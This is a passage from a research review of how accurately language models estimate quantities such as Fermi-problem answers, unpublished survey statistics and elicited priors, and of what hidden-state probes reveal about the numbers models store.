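Sentinel, a project building a new set of Fermi problems, ran a leading model on 557 of the realFP questions in May 2026. Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026) doesn't name the model, which showed its reasoning and had no special training for the task. The model's average score was 0.606 and its median was 0.737. The median corresponds to a log error of 0.79, so half of the answers were within a factor of about six of the reference.

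The model is probably better than this suggests, because some of the reference answers are wrong. Sentinel found a physics problem whose original solution used the wrong formula, and warns that other low scores may come from ambiguous questions or mismatched units. Kalyan and colleagues acknowledge that their facts aren't always accurate.

Problems with long solutions were no harder for the model than problems with short ones. It averaged 0.608 on problems whose reference solution has at most two steps, 0.599 on those with three or four, and 0.602 on those with five or more. This is surprising if each part adds its own error. With independent errors of 0.3 each, the typical error would be 0.42 for two parts and 0.73 for six, and that increase would lower the score by roughly 0.1.

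One possible explanation is that the model found shorter routes than the reference solutions. Another is that one badly estimated part usually matters more than all the others together. Also, only 49 problems have long solutions, so chance could hide much of a drop that size.

The size of the answer mattered more. Scores averaged 0.671 for answers between 1 and 1,000, 0.530 for answers above a billion and 0.391 for answers below 1. Magnitude compression would lower scores at both ends, but so would confusion over units. For example, a model that answers "5" for 5% is wrong by a factor of 100 if the reference is 0.05.

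### Filling the Grand Canyon with concrete

One of Sentinel's own problems shows how an error in one part can make the whole answer wrong. The problem is to work out what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's worth of the world's concrete would fill. Sentinel (2026) published both a sourced solution and a model's full reasoning. The table compares the middle of each range.

| Quantity | Reference solution | Model | Log error |
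|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete made in a year | 11.8 billion m³ | 1.7 billion m³ | −0.83 |
| Volume of the canyon | 4,170 billion m³ | 3,760 billion m³ | −0.04 |
| Fraction of the canyon filled | 0.28% | 0.046% | −0.79 |

The model estimated the canyon's volume well. It multiplied length, width and depth, then took 30–50% of the result because the sides slope. But it may not have relied on this calculation alone, since it also recalled estimates of "around 4,000 km³", close to the official figure.

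Nearly all of the error came from the concrete. The model wrote that it had seen estimates of 4 to 5 billion tonnes a year, but the reference solution implies about 28 billion. The model's figure is close to the printed figure for cement, 4.0 to 4.2 billion tonnes. Cement is the powder that binds concrete and makes up about a seventh of its weight, so using the cement figure for concrete would make the estimate about seven times too low, and the model's estimate was 6.8 times too low.

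This diagnosis is based only on reading the transcript, and nobody has tested whether the model confused the two materials. It could instead have learned the wrong figure from web pages that confuse them. If the diagnosis is right, the model replaced a quantity that text states less often with a related one that text states more often, like giving a kettle's empty weight as its full weight. This is one answer to one question, so it illustrates how the hypothesis could be true but isn't much evidence for it.

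The model also gave a range of 0.01% to 0.1%, which excluded the reference answer. About a third of the 99% ranges in the test by Epstein and colleagues also excluded the reference answer.

### Averaging thirty answers

If mistakes like this were random, averaging a model's answers over many attempts would remove most of them. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 529 realFP problems, most of them about 350 times each. The best model's answers were within a factor of about three of the correct value 34% of the time, and the weakest model's were 12% of the time.

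The models gave quick estimates. The prompts told them to work step by step but to write the final answer before the explanation, and the researchers had turned off extended thinking. The results may not apply to models that calculate at length before they answer.

Fortuna and Bertalanič split the log error of each answer into three parts:

log error = overall bias + error shared by all the model's answers to the question + random error

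Suppose a model has no overall bias, and the geometric mean of its estimates of the petrol a car uses in its lifetime is twice the true value. The shared error is then 0.30, the base-10 log of 2, and the random error is the scatter of the estimates around that mean. For the median model, shared error accounted for 90.6% of the variance in error across questions.

Averaging can reduce only the random part. If the total variance for one answer is 1, the variance for the average of N answers is:

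0.906 + 0.094 ÷ N

For 30 answers this is 0.909, and more answers cannot bring it below 0.906. Using 30 answers instead of one reduced the average size of the log error, with very large errors capped, by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. If the errors had been equally likely to fall on either side of the true value, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

Larger commercial models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is limited. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) put five realFP questions to three models from 2025, asking each question 30 times. The table covers four of the questions. Each cell gives the average error of single answers, then the error of their mean.

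| Question and reference answer | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly income worldwide, $11,428 | 19% → 14% | 29% → 20% | 13% → 6% |
| Cost of rebuilding New York's subway, $450 billion | 135% → 126% | 421% → 403% | 42% → 41% |
| Petrol a car uses in its lifetime, 19,200 litres | 42% → 39% | 24% → 13% | 88% → 86% |
| Units of blood donated in a day, 40,700 | 20% → 9% | 17% → 1% | 65% → 55% |

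Averaging its answers helped Gemini a lot with blood donations, because they fell on both sides of the reference, but it hardly helped Claude with petrol, because most of Claude's answers were too high. Nobody has rebuilt the subway, so the "error" on that question is only the difference from someone else's estimate.

Brenne and Meske first tried questions about historical dates, celebrities' ages and countries' income per person. They dropped these because the models recalled or looked up the answers, which left almost no variation to average. One would expect this of explicit quantities, but the researchers didn't publish a comparison of the two kinds of question.

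### Marbles in a measuring cup

Averaging worked much better in *Probing LLM World Models*, by Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025). They asked models how many marbles, M&Ms or US quarters fill each of five containers, such as a shot glass or an Altoids tin. They counted the objects by hand, which avoids the errors in realFP's answer key. These counts are probably rare in text, but the sizes of the containers and coins often appear there.

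A one-cup measure, for example, holds about 237 millilitres. A typical marble is 16 mm across and has a volume of about 2.1 millilitres, so 113 marbles have the same volume as the cup. Loosely packed spheres fill only about 60% of a space, which brings the estimate down to 68. The true count was 62. An estimate of 113, which ignores the gaps, would have a log error of only 0.26.

The models often did far worse. In one answer, Mixtral 8x7B, a model from 2023, put the cup's volume at 3,844 cubic inches (63 litres) and concluded that it holds 73,384 marbles. Another answer was that no marble would fit. Recipes and kitchen shops often state the size of a cup, so a lack of printed values can't explain the wrong volume.

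The model didn't repeat the mistake in its other answers, so the median of 30 answers was a reasonable 81. The table shows the average error over all 15 questions as a multiple of the true count, so 1.00 means an error of 100%.

| Model | One answer | Median of 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 29.16 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.82 | 0.64 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.81 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.55 | 0.49 |
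| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The two best models did slightly better than university students who knew the objects well, whose median estimate had an error of 0.57. Chuang and colleagues conclude that language models have a "world model" good enough for such estimates.

The scores are less impressive when compared with a constant guess. Answering "24" to every question would give an error of about 0.65, and answering "0" would give exactly 1.00, the same as GPT-4's median. The measure also exaggerates the benefit of taking the median. An estimate that is too low can't have an error above 1, but the answer of 73,384 marbles has an error of nearly 1,200, so discarding a few extremely high answers greatly improves the average.

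Fortuna and Bertalanič repeated the container questions with 14 of their models and measured log errors. Averaging 30 answers gave a median gain of only 2.1%. One model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, improved by 21.7%, and only about a fifth of its error on these questions was shared between its answers. Averaging helps when a model is roughly right but makes occasional mistakes. On most realFP questions, though, the models' answers are consistently wrong in the same direction.

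### Letting models discuss the answer

A discussion could do more than an average, because one participant might notice another's mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of five copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own twice. The typical spread of the copies' answers fell by 93%, but the error they shared barely changed. Averaging and discussion together made the answers only 2.1% better than a single one and required fifteen times as much generated text.

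In a second round of experiments, copies that revised their answers without seeing the others' did about as well as copies that saw them, so sharing answers had no measurable benefit. This may be because all the copies have the same wrong idea of an ingredient and so can't correct each other.

Different models might have learned different things. When five models of similar accuracy pooled their answers, the error was 6.6% lower than the average error of teams made up of copies of a single one of those models. But Fortuna and Bertalanič scored 4,928 combinations of models, and none was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model. They draw no conclusion about debates between different models, because a software fault had garbled some of the numbers given to the models.

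In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) did find a benefit from such debates. They showed small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google photographs of a jar containing between 38 and 589 disks. When one model from each company discussed the number, the group's average squared log error was 0.164, compared with 0.195 for the average of its members' first answers. Discussion among three copies of the same model brought no improvement.

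Even so, Google's model alone was more accurate than the mixed groups. The task also differs from a text-only Fermi problem. Each photograph showed the disks and a coin for scale, so the models' readings of the image could differ, whereas a model estimating the world's concrete can draw only on its training.

### What causes the shared error?

If the hypothesis is right, we would expect models to share errors. When training text rarely states one part of a quantity, a model may get that part wrong in the same way every time, and other models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. The 15 models did tend to err on the same questions and in the same direction. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the effect of magnitude compression, the errors of different models still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69.

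But a vague question or a wrong reference answer would also make all the models appear to err together, and Fortuna and Bertalanič say their results don't identify the cause. They looked for wrong reference answers by searching for questions where the models largely agreed with each other but differed from the reference by a factor of 30 or more. They found 29 such questions, or 5.5% of the total. Four of these could be checked independently, and the models were right about all four.

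Removing the 29 questions lowered the typical log error only from 1.86 to 1.78, so such mistakes aren't the main cause. But the search would have missed smaller mistakes and any wrong reference answers on questions where the models disagreed with each other.

Bad arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In another experiment, a mixed group of models listed the quantities to multiply, and a calculator did the multiplication. This increased the average log error by 0.54, a factor of about 3.5, and raised the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 from 51.5% to 66.9%. In 2021, programs built on T5's own facts also did worse than its direct answers. Guessing immediately worked better for these models, presumably because a guess stays near familiar values, while several wrong factors can multiply into an absurd value.

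Giving the models a list of general constants, such as the world's population and the density of steel, made the results worse still. But the list was the same for every question, so it usually didn't contain the number a model was missing.

A better test would be to supply the missing number. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) did this with the positions of political parties in Japan and South Korea, using numerical scores that researchers had assigned. Without the scores, seven commercial models ranked four parties much more accurately than the best constant answer would, but placed a single party on the scale less accurately than a constant answer would. When the prompt included the scores, the models placed parties almost perfectly.

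The paper's explanation, that text about parties contains far more comparison than measurement, is close to the hypothesis. But the final test was very easy because the prompt contained the values the models needed. It shows that the models understood the scale, but it doesn't show why they lacked the values.

For Fermi problems, researchers could give a model one ingredient at a time and see which one reduces its error most. In the problem about concrete, the hypothesis predicts that the error will fall a lot when the model is given the weight of the world's concrete, and hardly at all when it is given the volume of the canyon. Researchers could then count how often training text states each ingredient. One of the 15 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested is OLMo 2, whose training text is public, so they could do this with existing answers.

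## How well do models estimate statistics that nobody has published?

Researchers can calculate new statistics from raw data to get quantities that text almost never states. For example, many articles give the average weight of American adults, but probably none gives the average for those who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. Anyone with the survey data can calculate that figure and compare it with a model's estimate. OpenEstimate, the test by Renda and colleagues, consists mostly of such figures.

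### Averages for random groups

The statistics come from NHANES, a US health survey, company finances from the data provider PitchBook, and job adverts from Glassdoor. A program picks up to three conditions at random, such as having diabetes, and keeps only the people, companies or jobs that meet them. It skips groups that are too small and calculates an average for each remaining group, such as average weight, funding or salary. In one question, models estimate the average funding of non-technology companies outside the US with more than ten employees.

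Of the 178 statistics, 19 cover a whole dataset, 53 have one condition, 60 have two and 46 have three. Some of the figures for whole datasets have certainly been published, and some with one condition may have been. The 106 with two or three conditions are much less likely to have been published.

Models give each answer as a probability distribution, choosing its shape (normal, lognormal or beta) and the numbers that set its centre and width. The width should show the model's uncertainty about the group's average, not how much its members differ from each other.

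This format itself causes errors. For a lognormal distribution, the model must give the natural logarithm of its middle estimate. The prompt includes a warning that writing 30 to mean 30 dollars would produce an estimate of 10 trillion dollars. Llama 3.1 8B made such large mistakes with units that Renda and colleagues left it out of their main analysis.

### How many observations is an estimate worth?

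Renda and colleagues also count how often a model's estimate is closer to the true value than an estimate from a small random sample of the group. The table shows the results for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. The last two columns show how often a sample combined with the model's estimate did better than the same sample alone.

| Dataset | Model beats 5 observations | Model beats 30 observations | Model plus 5 beats 5 alone | Model plus 30 beats 30 alone |
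|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 74% | 38% | 70% | 50% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% | 70% | 82% |
| Salaries | 37% | 9% | 71% | 71% |

Renda and colleagues conclude that a model's estimate is worth about five observations. The differences between the datasets don't show that the model knows more about health than about salaries, because the value of an estimate also depends on how much individuals vary:

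value in observations = (standard deviation of individuals ÷ error of the estimate)²

Suppose salaries in a group average $100,000, with a standard deviation of $30,000. The average of five adverts then has a typical error of about $13,000, and the average of four has a typical error of $15,000. An estimate that is 15% too high is therefore only about as accurate as the average of four adverts. Funding varies far more between companies. If its standard deviation is ten times the average, an estimate of twice the true average is about as accurate as the average of 100 companies. The funding estimate has a log error five times larger than the salary estimate (0.30 compared with 0.06), but it does much better when accuracy is measured by equivalent sample size.

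Large variation probably also explains why o4-mini did as well against samples of 30 companies as against samples of five. A few companies raise enormous sums, and a sample of 30 will usually miss them.

Small samples also do worse when the statistic is a percentage. The method that turns a sample into an estimate initially treats all percentages as equally likely, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If 2% of a group has a disease, a random sample of five people will usually include no cases, and the method will then estimate one in seven, or 14%. Any lower answer from a model would be more accurate. Models may have beaten small samples on some health statistics for this reason.

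The models look worse when judged by average error. Most were no better than estimates made from five observations, and some were significantly worse. A model can be more accurate in most comparisons and still have a high average error if a few of its estimates are very far off.

### Scoring the whole distribution

Renda and colleagues also score each distribution with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the distribution as a whole lies from the true value, so lower scores are better. For a model that gives one value with no uncertainty, the score equals the size of the error. Suppose the true average weight is 80 kg and a model's best estimate is 83 kg, with a normal distribution around it. The score is 2.4 if the standard deviation is 1 kg, 1.8 if it is 3 kg and 2.7 if it is 10 kg. A distribution can therefore score worse because it is too narrow or too wide.

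The next table divides each model's score by that of the five-observation estimate, so a figure below 1 means that the model did better.

| Model | Health | Company finance | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.17 | 1.01 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 1.35 | 0.99 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.65 | 1.04 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.86 | 1.10 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.76 | 1.13 | 4.56 |

No model clearly did better than a sample of five observations on this measure. Even on health, where o4-mini's best estimates were usually closer to the true values than the sample's, its distributions scored worse.

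All the models tended to overestimate. On all three datasets, the true value fell in the lowest quarter of a model's distribution more often than the 25% expected from a calibrated model.

Narrower distributions tended to come with more accurate estimates on health, but not reliably on finance or salaries. On finance, even the best models' intervals had to extend three standard deviations either side of the centre to include 80% of the true values, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated normal distribution. Changing the prompt, the amount of reasoning or how the models were asked for the distribution made little difference.

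These results show that models' confidence can be a poor guide to their accuracy on statistics that are unlikely to be in print. Renda and colleagues don't report these statistics separately from published ones, so the results don't show whether confidence is a worse guide for them.

### Why a poor estimate can still help

The salary estimates were usually less accurate than an average of five adverts, but combining the two was usually more accurate than using the adverts alone. Suppose, for example, that the weights of people in a group have a standard deviation of 20 kg, and five random members average 78 kg. An average of five has a typical error of 20 ÷ √5 = 8.9 kg. A model estimates 90 kg with a standard deviation of 10 kg, which makes its estimate slightly less reliable than the sample average.

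Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior estimate with new data, weights each number here by one divided by its squared error. That is 1/80 for the sample and 1/100 for the model, or 56% and 44% of the total:

combined estimate = 0.56 × 78 + 0.44 × 90 = 83.3 kg

Combining the sample's estimate with the model's gives a typical error of 6.7 kg, lower than either has alone. The two errors will often partly cancel because the sample's error comes from who happened to be in it, while the model's comes from what it learned.

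However, the benefit depends on the model's stated uncertainty. If the model's errors are typically 10 kg but it gives a standard deviation of 2 kg, its estimate gets 95% of the weight. The combined estimate then has a typical error of 9.5 kg, which is larger than the error from using the five people alone.

### Are narrower groups harder to estimate?

Comparing errors on whole datasets, whose averages text often states, with errors on random subgroups would bear directly on the hypothesis. Renda and colleagues don't report errors by number of conditions, and the comparison would have problems even if they did. They kept a subgroup only if its average differed from the overall average by at least 5%. This selection alone would make subgroups look harder, because a model that always repeated the published overall average could be exactly right about the whole dataset but would be wrong about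 every subgroup. Also, 14 of the 19 statistics for whole datasets are about health and only one is about salaries, so the comparison would partly be between topics.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) is the closest available test. It used ten US datasets on subjects such as health, crime and drug use. In 75 tasks, models estimated how something varied with one characteristic, such as diabetes by state. In another 94, they used two to five characteristics at once, such as age, sex and income. A score of 0 means the estimates were no better than a guess made without any knowledge of the subject, and 100 means they were statistically indistinguishable from the truth. The best average scores were 22 for one characteristic and 17 for several.

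This small drop is hard to interpret, because the two sets of tasks cover different datasets and the harder set also has a stricter zero point. Scores didn't clearly fall as the number of characteristics rose from two to five, but there were few tasks at each level.

The scores on individual datasets fit the hypothesis better. Models did best on four of the ten datasets, and the exact tables for three of those four are online. But these three cover the sex or race of people in different jobs, degree courses and arrest records. Ordinary prose conveys much of this without figures, for example that most nurses are women, so models might have done well even without the tables.

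Plečko and colleagues mostly asked models questions such as whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and treated the probability the model assigned to "yes" as its estimate. Asking for the percentage directly raised the score of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 17 to 33 on the harder tasks. Answering with the true national average for every group would have scored 46, higher than any model they tested.

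*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) similarly found that answers models gave while playing survey respondents predicted the views of three population groups no better than national averages did. The paper suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the models may have captured some of the differences between groups but got the overall level wrong. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) calculates that, for opinion questions in the US General Social Survey, knowing the overall result is as useful for estimating a group's views as interviewing 36 of its members.

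An unpublished figure for a group may therefore be fairly easy to estimate if the figure for the whole population has been published. This would weaken the effect the hypothesis predicts, at least for groups that resemble that population.

### Learning a percentage from stories

Plečko and colleagues also tested whether models can learn a percentage from text that implies it but never states it. They had a model write a short story about each of 2,500 people from a national survey of drug use. In one, a 22-year-old bookshop worker who sketches in his spare time has never smoked marijuana. Together, the stories reflected how common drug use is in each group, but none gave a percentage.

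They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B further on the stories and asked the models for the percentages. For groups defined by one characteristic, Llama improved on six of ten tasks and Mistral on three. For groups defined by several characteristics, neither model improved on any of the 33 tasks.

This resembles estimating a kettle's weight from ordinary prose. But it is weak evidence about larger models, and the 2,500 stories include only a handful for each narrow group. Plečko and colleagues chose not to train models on the percentages because they wanted to test a different kind of learning. Training on the percentages would have shown how much stating a number helps.

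### Newer models

OpenEstimate appears to have no results for models released in 2026. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 11 models, including several from late 2025. The test's 400 statistics cover health, personality and pay, and some come from NHANES and Glassdoor. With the most reasoning, the typical error was 21% for Gemini 3 Pro and 23% for Claude Opus 4.5, or log errors of roughly 0.1.

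Other recent models did much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates were typically off by 80–89%, compared with 39% for the older GPT-4.1. A difference in knowledge seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Some of Sonnet's errors may have come from the answer format, since writing 0.4 for 40% counts as a 99% error.

Hobor and colleagues say that their statistics don't appear verbatim in published sources, but this is doubtful for some of them. For example, the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes is a standard figure in reports on smoking.

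Hobor and colleagues also compared the models with a program that always answers 50%. The models were closer to the truth on 89% of the personality questions but only 61% of the NHANES questions. The researchers attribute this difference to models having more information about commonly discussed topics than about specialised health data. But the personality questions ask how many people have extreme scores, and if few people do, nearly any low answer is closer to the truth than 50%. On NHANES, the models beat the program 97.5% of the time when the true figure was below 20%, and 58% of the time when it was above 50%.

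The models' median answer on the NHANES percentages was 18%, while the true median was 40%. Models overestimated on OpenEstimate, so they don't seem to err in one direction on all unpublished statistics. The models were also overconfident, with 95% ranges that contained the true value only 9–44% of the time.

In a small experiment, web search made the estimates worse overall, especially on NHANES. One possible reason is that a search for an unpublished figure finds a published one for a different group.

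### Weather and house prices

A prior is a distribution that someone states before seeing the data, and an elicited prior comes from asking an expert. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) asked models for priors on daily temperature and rainfall in 25 cities in December. They then counted how many days of weather records a simple statistical method needed to predict the weather better than the models' priors did.

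In many cases, the model's prior was almost useless. Priors were slightly better for large cities, which is expected if models learn from how often text mentions a place or its weather, but the study can't separate these two causes. Travel guides often print a city's typical December temperature, so the poor results also show that models could do badly on widely published quantities. However, the study used old models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

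Selby and colleagues found that stated confidence depended more on the model than on the task. When asked about percentages in fields such as healthcare and marketing, Mistral 7B sometimes gave distributions as narrow as those you would expect after observing 1,000 cases or more.

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked models for quantities that are probably even rarer in print, such as how much each feature of a home affects its price when the other features stay the same. They combined the answers of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with small samples and compared the results with the best standard method that didn't use a language model. With samples of 20, the models' answers clearly helped on one of four datasets, where they lowered prediction error by 5.8%. They helped slightly on two and increased the average error on the fourth. On 18 further problems,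 they helped on six and did harm on four.

The clear improvement was on New York housing data from 2026. These data are too recent to have been in the training text, so the model must have estimated the effects from more general knowledge about housing.

Much of the error arose because the models tended to give the effect of each feature without holding the others fixed. For example, homes with more bedrooms usually cost more, but an extra bedroom may add little if the floor area stays the same. Text probably describes the simple relationship more often than the adjusted one, so the models may again have replaced a rarely stated quantity with a more common one, as in the problem about concrete and cement. As with Fermi problems, asking repeatedly didn't help, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer.

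### Predicting the test scores of AI systems

An AI system's score on a new test is also unpublished until someone runs the test. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict such scores from the system's name, a few public facts about it and some sample questions. They then updated the prediction as they learned which of the system's answers were right:

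prediction = (correct answers + 4m) ÷ (answers seen + 4)

Here m is Claude's estimate moved a quarter of the way towards 50%, so an estimate of 90% gives an m of 0.8. If the system then gets two of its first four answers right, the new prediction is (2 + 3.2) ÷ 8, or 65%.

On the 24 benchmarks of a prediction competition, Claude's estimate was as informative as about four answers, and on a newer set of 44 it was as informative as about eight. The figure of four is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 0 to 10. In simulations, the estimate made almost no difference after about seven answers.

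Most of these systems and benchmarks came out before Claude's training cutoff, the date its training text ends, so Claude may have learned some of the scores. Results from an older model, GPT-4.1, give some indication of how a model does without them. When asked which of two systems scored higher, GPT-4.1 was right more often than a rule that always picks the newer system, by 21 percentage points, for systems released before its cutoff. For later systems, it did 4 points worse than the rule. But its training text also contains little or nothing else about later systems, so T and V fall together.

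Benchmarks that appeared after the cutoff are a better test, because a model's training text may cover a system well but can't include its score on them. On eight such benchmarks, Claude did only 2 points better than the rule, with a 90% interval from −1 to 6. This is what the hypothesis predicts, but new benchmarks may also include more new systems. Shan and colleagues found new systems harder to rank even with a formula that uses no language model. A fairer comparison would use the same older systems on benchmarks from before and after the cutoff.

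## Do models lack the quantity, or fail to put it into numerals?

If text rarely states how heavy a full kettle is, a model may never learn the weight. Or it may learn the rough weight but write a number that doesn't match it. The hypothesis is about the first failure. If the second is common, models could misjudge quantities for reasons that have little to do with how often text states them.

### Knowledge errors and mapping errors

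Psychologists make the same distinction for people. In *Modeling Judgment Errors in Naturalistic Numerical Estimation*, Zou and Bhatia (2019) call a wrong belief a knowledge error and a wrong report of a correct belief a mapping error. (Brown and Siegler use "mapping knowledge" differently, to mean knowledge of how items rank.) They asked 50 people in the United States to estimate the calories in 100 grams of 200 foods, and 51 others to estimate infant mortality in 200 countries. On average, the estimates were 45 calories too low and 53 deaths per 1,000 births too high.

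Zou and Bhatia then compared two kinds of formula for predicting the group's average estimate of each item. The mapping formulas apply a curve to the true value, as if people knew the right figure but distorted it when answering. The knowledge formula uses a word vector instead of the true value. The vector is a list of 300 numbers that summarises which words tend to appear near the name of the food or country, and the formula learns how much weight to give each number. The researchers tested every formula on items they had left out of the fitting.

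| Correlation with people's average estimates | Calories | Infant mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Best mapping formula | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Knowledge formula | 0.83 | 0.83 |

They conclude that people err mainly because they misuse what they know. The formula linked words about dining out, such as "restaurant" and "menu", with overestimates of calories, and words such as "Iraqi" and "Cuban" with overestimates of infant mortality.

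The comparison puts the mapping formulas at a slight disadvantage, because they assume that people know exact values, such as Nepal's infant mortality. The knowledge formula can also predict errors that come from mapping. If the words around "butter" indicate that it is high in calories, the formula can predict a distorted report of a correct belief as easily as a wrong belief. Still, word associations alone predicted people's estimates closely, so a language model trained on similar text could plausibly make similar mistakes.

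### Reading a number from inside a model

Nobody can look up what a person believes about butter, but researchers can record a model's hidden states. These are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token, with 4,096 numbers per list in Llama 2 7B. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted value = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

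The numbers h₁ to h₄₀₉₆ make up the hidden state, and w₁ to w₄₀₉₆ are the weights. Researchers choose the weights and the constant b to fit examples whose true values they know, then test the formula on new examples. If the predictions are good, the hidden states contain enough information to calculate the value with a weighted sum, though the model may not use that information.

Yuchi and colleagues asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, and used probes to estimate each number from the models' hidden states. For Mistral 7B, the typical error of these estimates was 2.3% on the artificial questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. The hidden states therefore contained the sizes of the numbers quite accurately, but the model's answers about which was larger were no better than chance.

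However, the classifiers that far outperformed the models' own answers had learned from many solved examples, while the models saw only one. Training the models on the task as well raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, close to the classifiers' 96%. Two models had originally scored about 50% because they nearly always picked the second number. All the models compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation, and GPT-4.1 scored 94% on mixed notation without extra training. The smaller models probably struggled more with an unfamiliar kind of question than with expressing magnitudes in general.

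The internal information did seem to matter. When the training also rewarded hidden states that made the comparison easy to read, average accuracy rose by another three points, although one of the seven models got slightly worse.

### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Weights and lengths come with units, so a model has to combine the number with the unit. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how close each comparison was by adding a term for the numbers to a term for the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, this gives:

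log₁₀(110 ÷ 1.2) + log₁₀(0.01 ÷ 1) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The 0.01 converts centimetres to metres. The total is just below zero, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models were accurate when the total was far from zero and made many more mistakes when it was close to zero.

The models seem to compare metric lengths more crudely than a person, who would probably convert both to centimetres. Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly a small Qwen3 model preferred one metric length to another. Among pairs that differed by less than a factor of about 1.6, a formula that used both lengths on a common scale explained under 4% of the variation in the model's preference, while one that used only which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 76%.

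They also replaced parts of the hidden states with parts taken from other questions. Replacing the parts that carry the two separate cues changed the answers in the expected way more reliably than replacing the parts that carry the converted lengths.

The models had to answer immediately, and a model that writes out the conversion first may not make these mistakes. If the same shortcuts affect learning, though, a model might learn less about a weight that text gives sometimes in pounds and sometimes in kilograms than the number of printed values suggests. Sasaki and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this happens, because it tests only how models compare quantities in a prompt.

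### Probing for remembered quantities

Yuchi et al. and Sasaki et al. both put the numbers in the question. A model asked for the weight of a kettle has to recall the number or work it out, and there is less evidence about that case.

The best evidence comes from Buckmann and colleagues, whose probes ranked US counties on uncommon statistics better than Llama's written answers did. The pattern also held for listed companies, and in four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, the probes' rank correlation was 16 points higher on average. On common statistics, such as population and unemployment, the written answers did as well as the probes or better.

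It is more likely that the probe supplies something the model lacks than that the model has learned the uncommon statistics but can't write them down. The researchers fitted each probe to true values from counties in other states, which gave it the usual level and range of, for example, overdue mortgages. The hidden states only had to show which counties are alike. In Brown and Siegler's terms, the model provided mapping knowledge and the other counties provided metric knowledge. Similarly, a probe fitted to the weights of 50 kitchen objects might estimate a kettle's weight well even if the model had no information about that weight in kilograms.

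Another experiment by Buckmann and colleagues suggests that the model's written answers lose some information. They trained a small network to predict a statistic without showing it any true values for that statistic. The network learned from true values for other statistics and from the model's written answers for the target statistic. Its rankings were 7.2 points better on average than those of the written answers. Some of this gain may come from smoothing, because a network trained on many noisy answers averages out their random errors.

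If models had the figures and merely struggled to produce them, reasoning before answering should also help. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the ordinary model it was built from. It wasn't consistently more accurate, but it did much better on the three county statistics where the ordinary model had done worst.

### What a successful probe can miss

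A probe can succeed even when nothing inside the model resembles a stored number. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated a well-known experiment that used probes to recover the years historical figures died from the hidden states of Llama 2. He then tried the same with word vectors like those Zou and Bhatia used, which involve no language model.

The word vectors explained 42–57% of the variation in year of death, and Llama 2 7B's hidden states explained 78%. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish people who share a name, explained 80% of the variation for the people they covered, compared with 82% for Llama 2.

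Neither method was precise. The dates covered nearly 2,800 years, and the typical error with Llama 2 was 95 years. The probes could hardly put deaths within the same century in order. They seem to have worked by placing each person in an era. Someone whose name often appears near "consul" and "legion" was probably a Roman, which is enough for a rough date even if no text gives the year.

Probes also miss numbers that a model can write. Llama gave the exact populations of many counties in its written answers, but Buckmann and colleagues' probes didn't reproduce them. So a probe's failure, like its success, is weak evidence of whether a model has a number.

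A stricter test is to alter the hidden states and check whether the answer changes. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses birth years in Llama 2 7B for this test because earlier work found that altering the right part of the hidden states changes the year the model gives. The paper argues that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to pick out features that predict the year but don't control the answer.

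There is good evidence, then, that models have an internal quantity for birth years that affects the numeral they write. But biographies usually state birth years. A similar test on quantities that text rarely states as numbers, such as the weight of a kettle or the time it takes to tie a shoe, would be more informative, but there doesn't seem to be one.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

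*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* separates missing facts from inaccessible ones without looking at hidden states. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, the researchers gave a model the original passage, cut off just before the answer. They counted the fact as stored if the model usually completed the passage correctly, or correctly answered a question placed after it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four separate questions without the passage.

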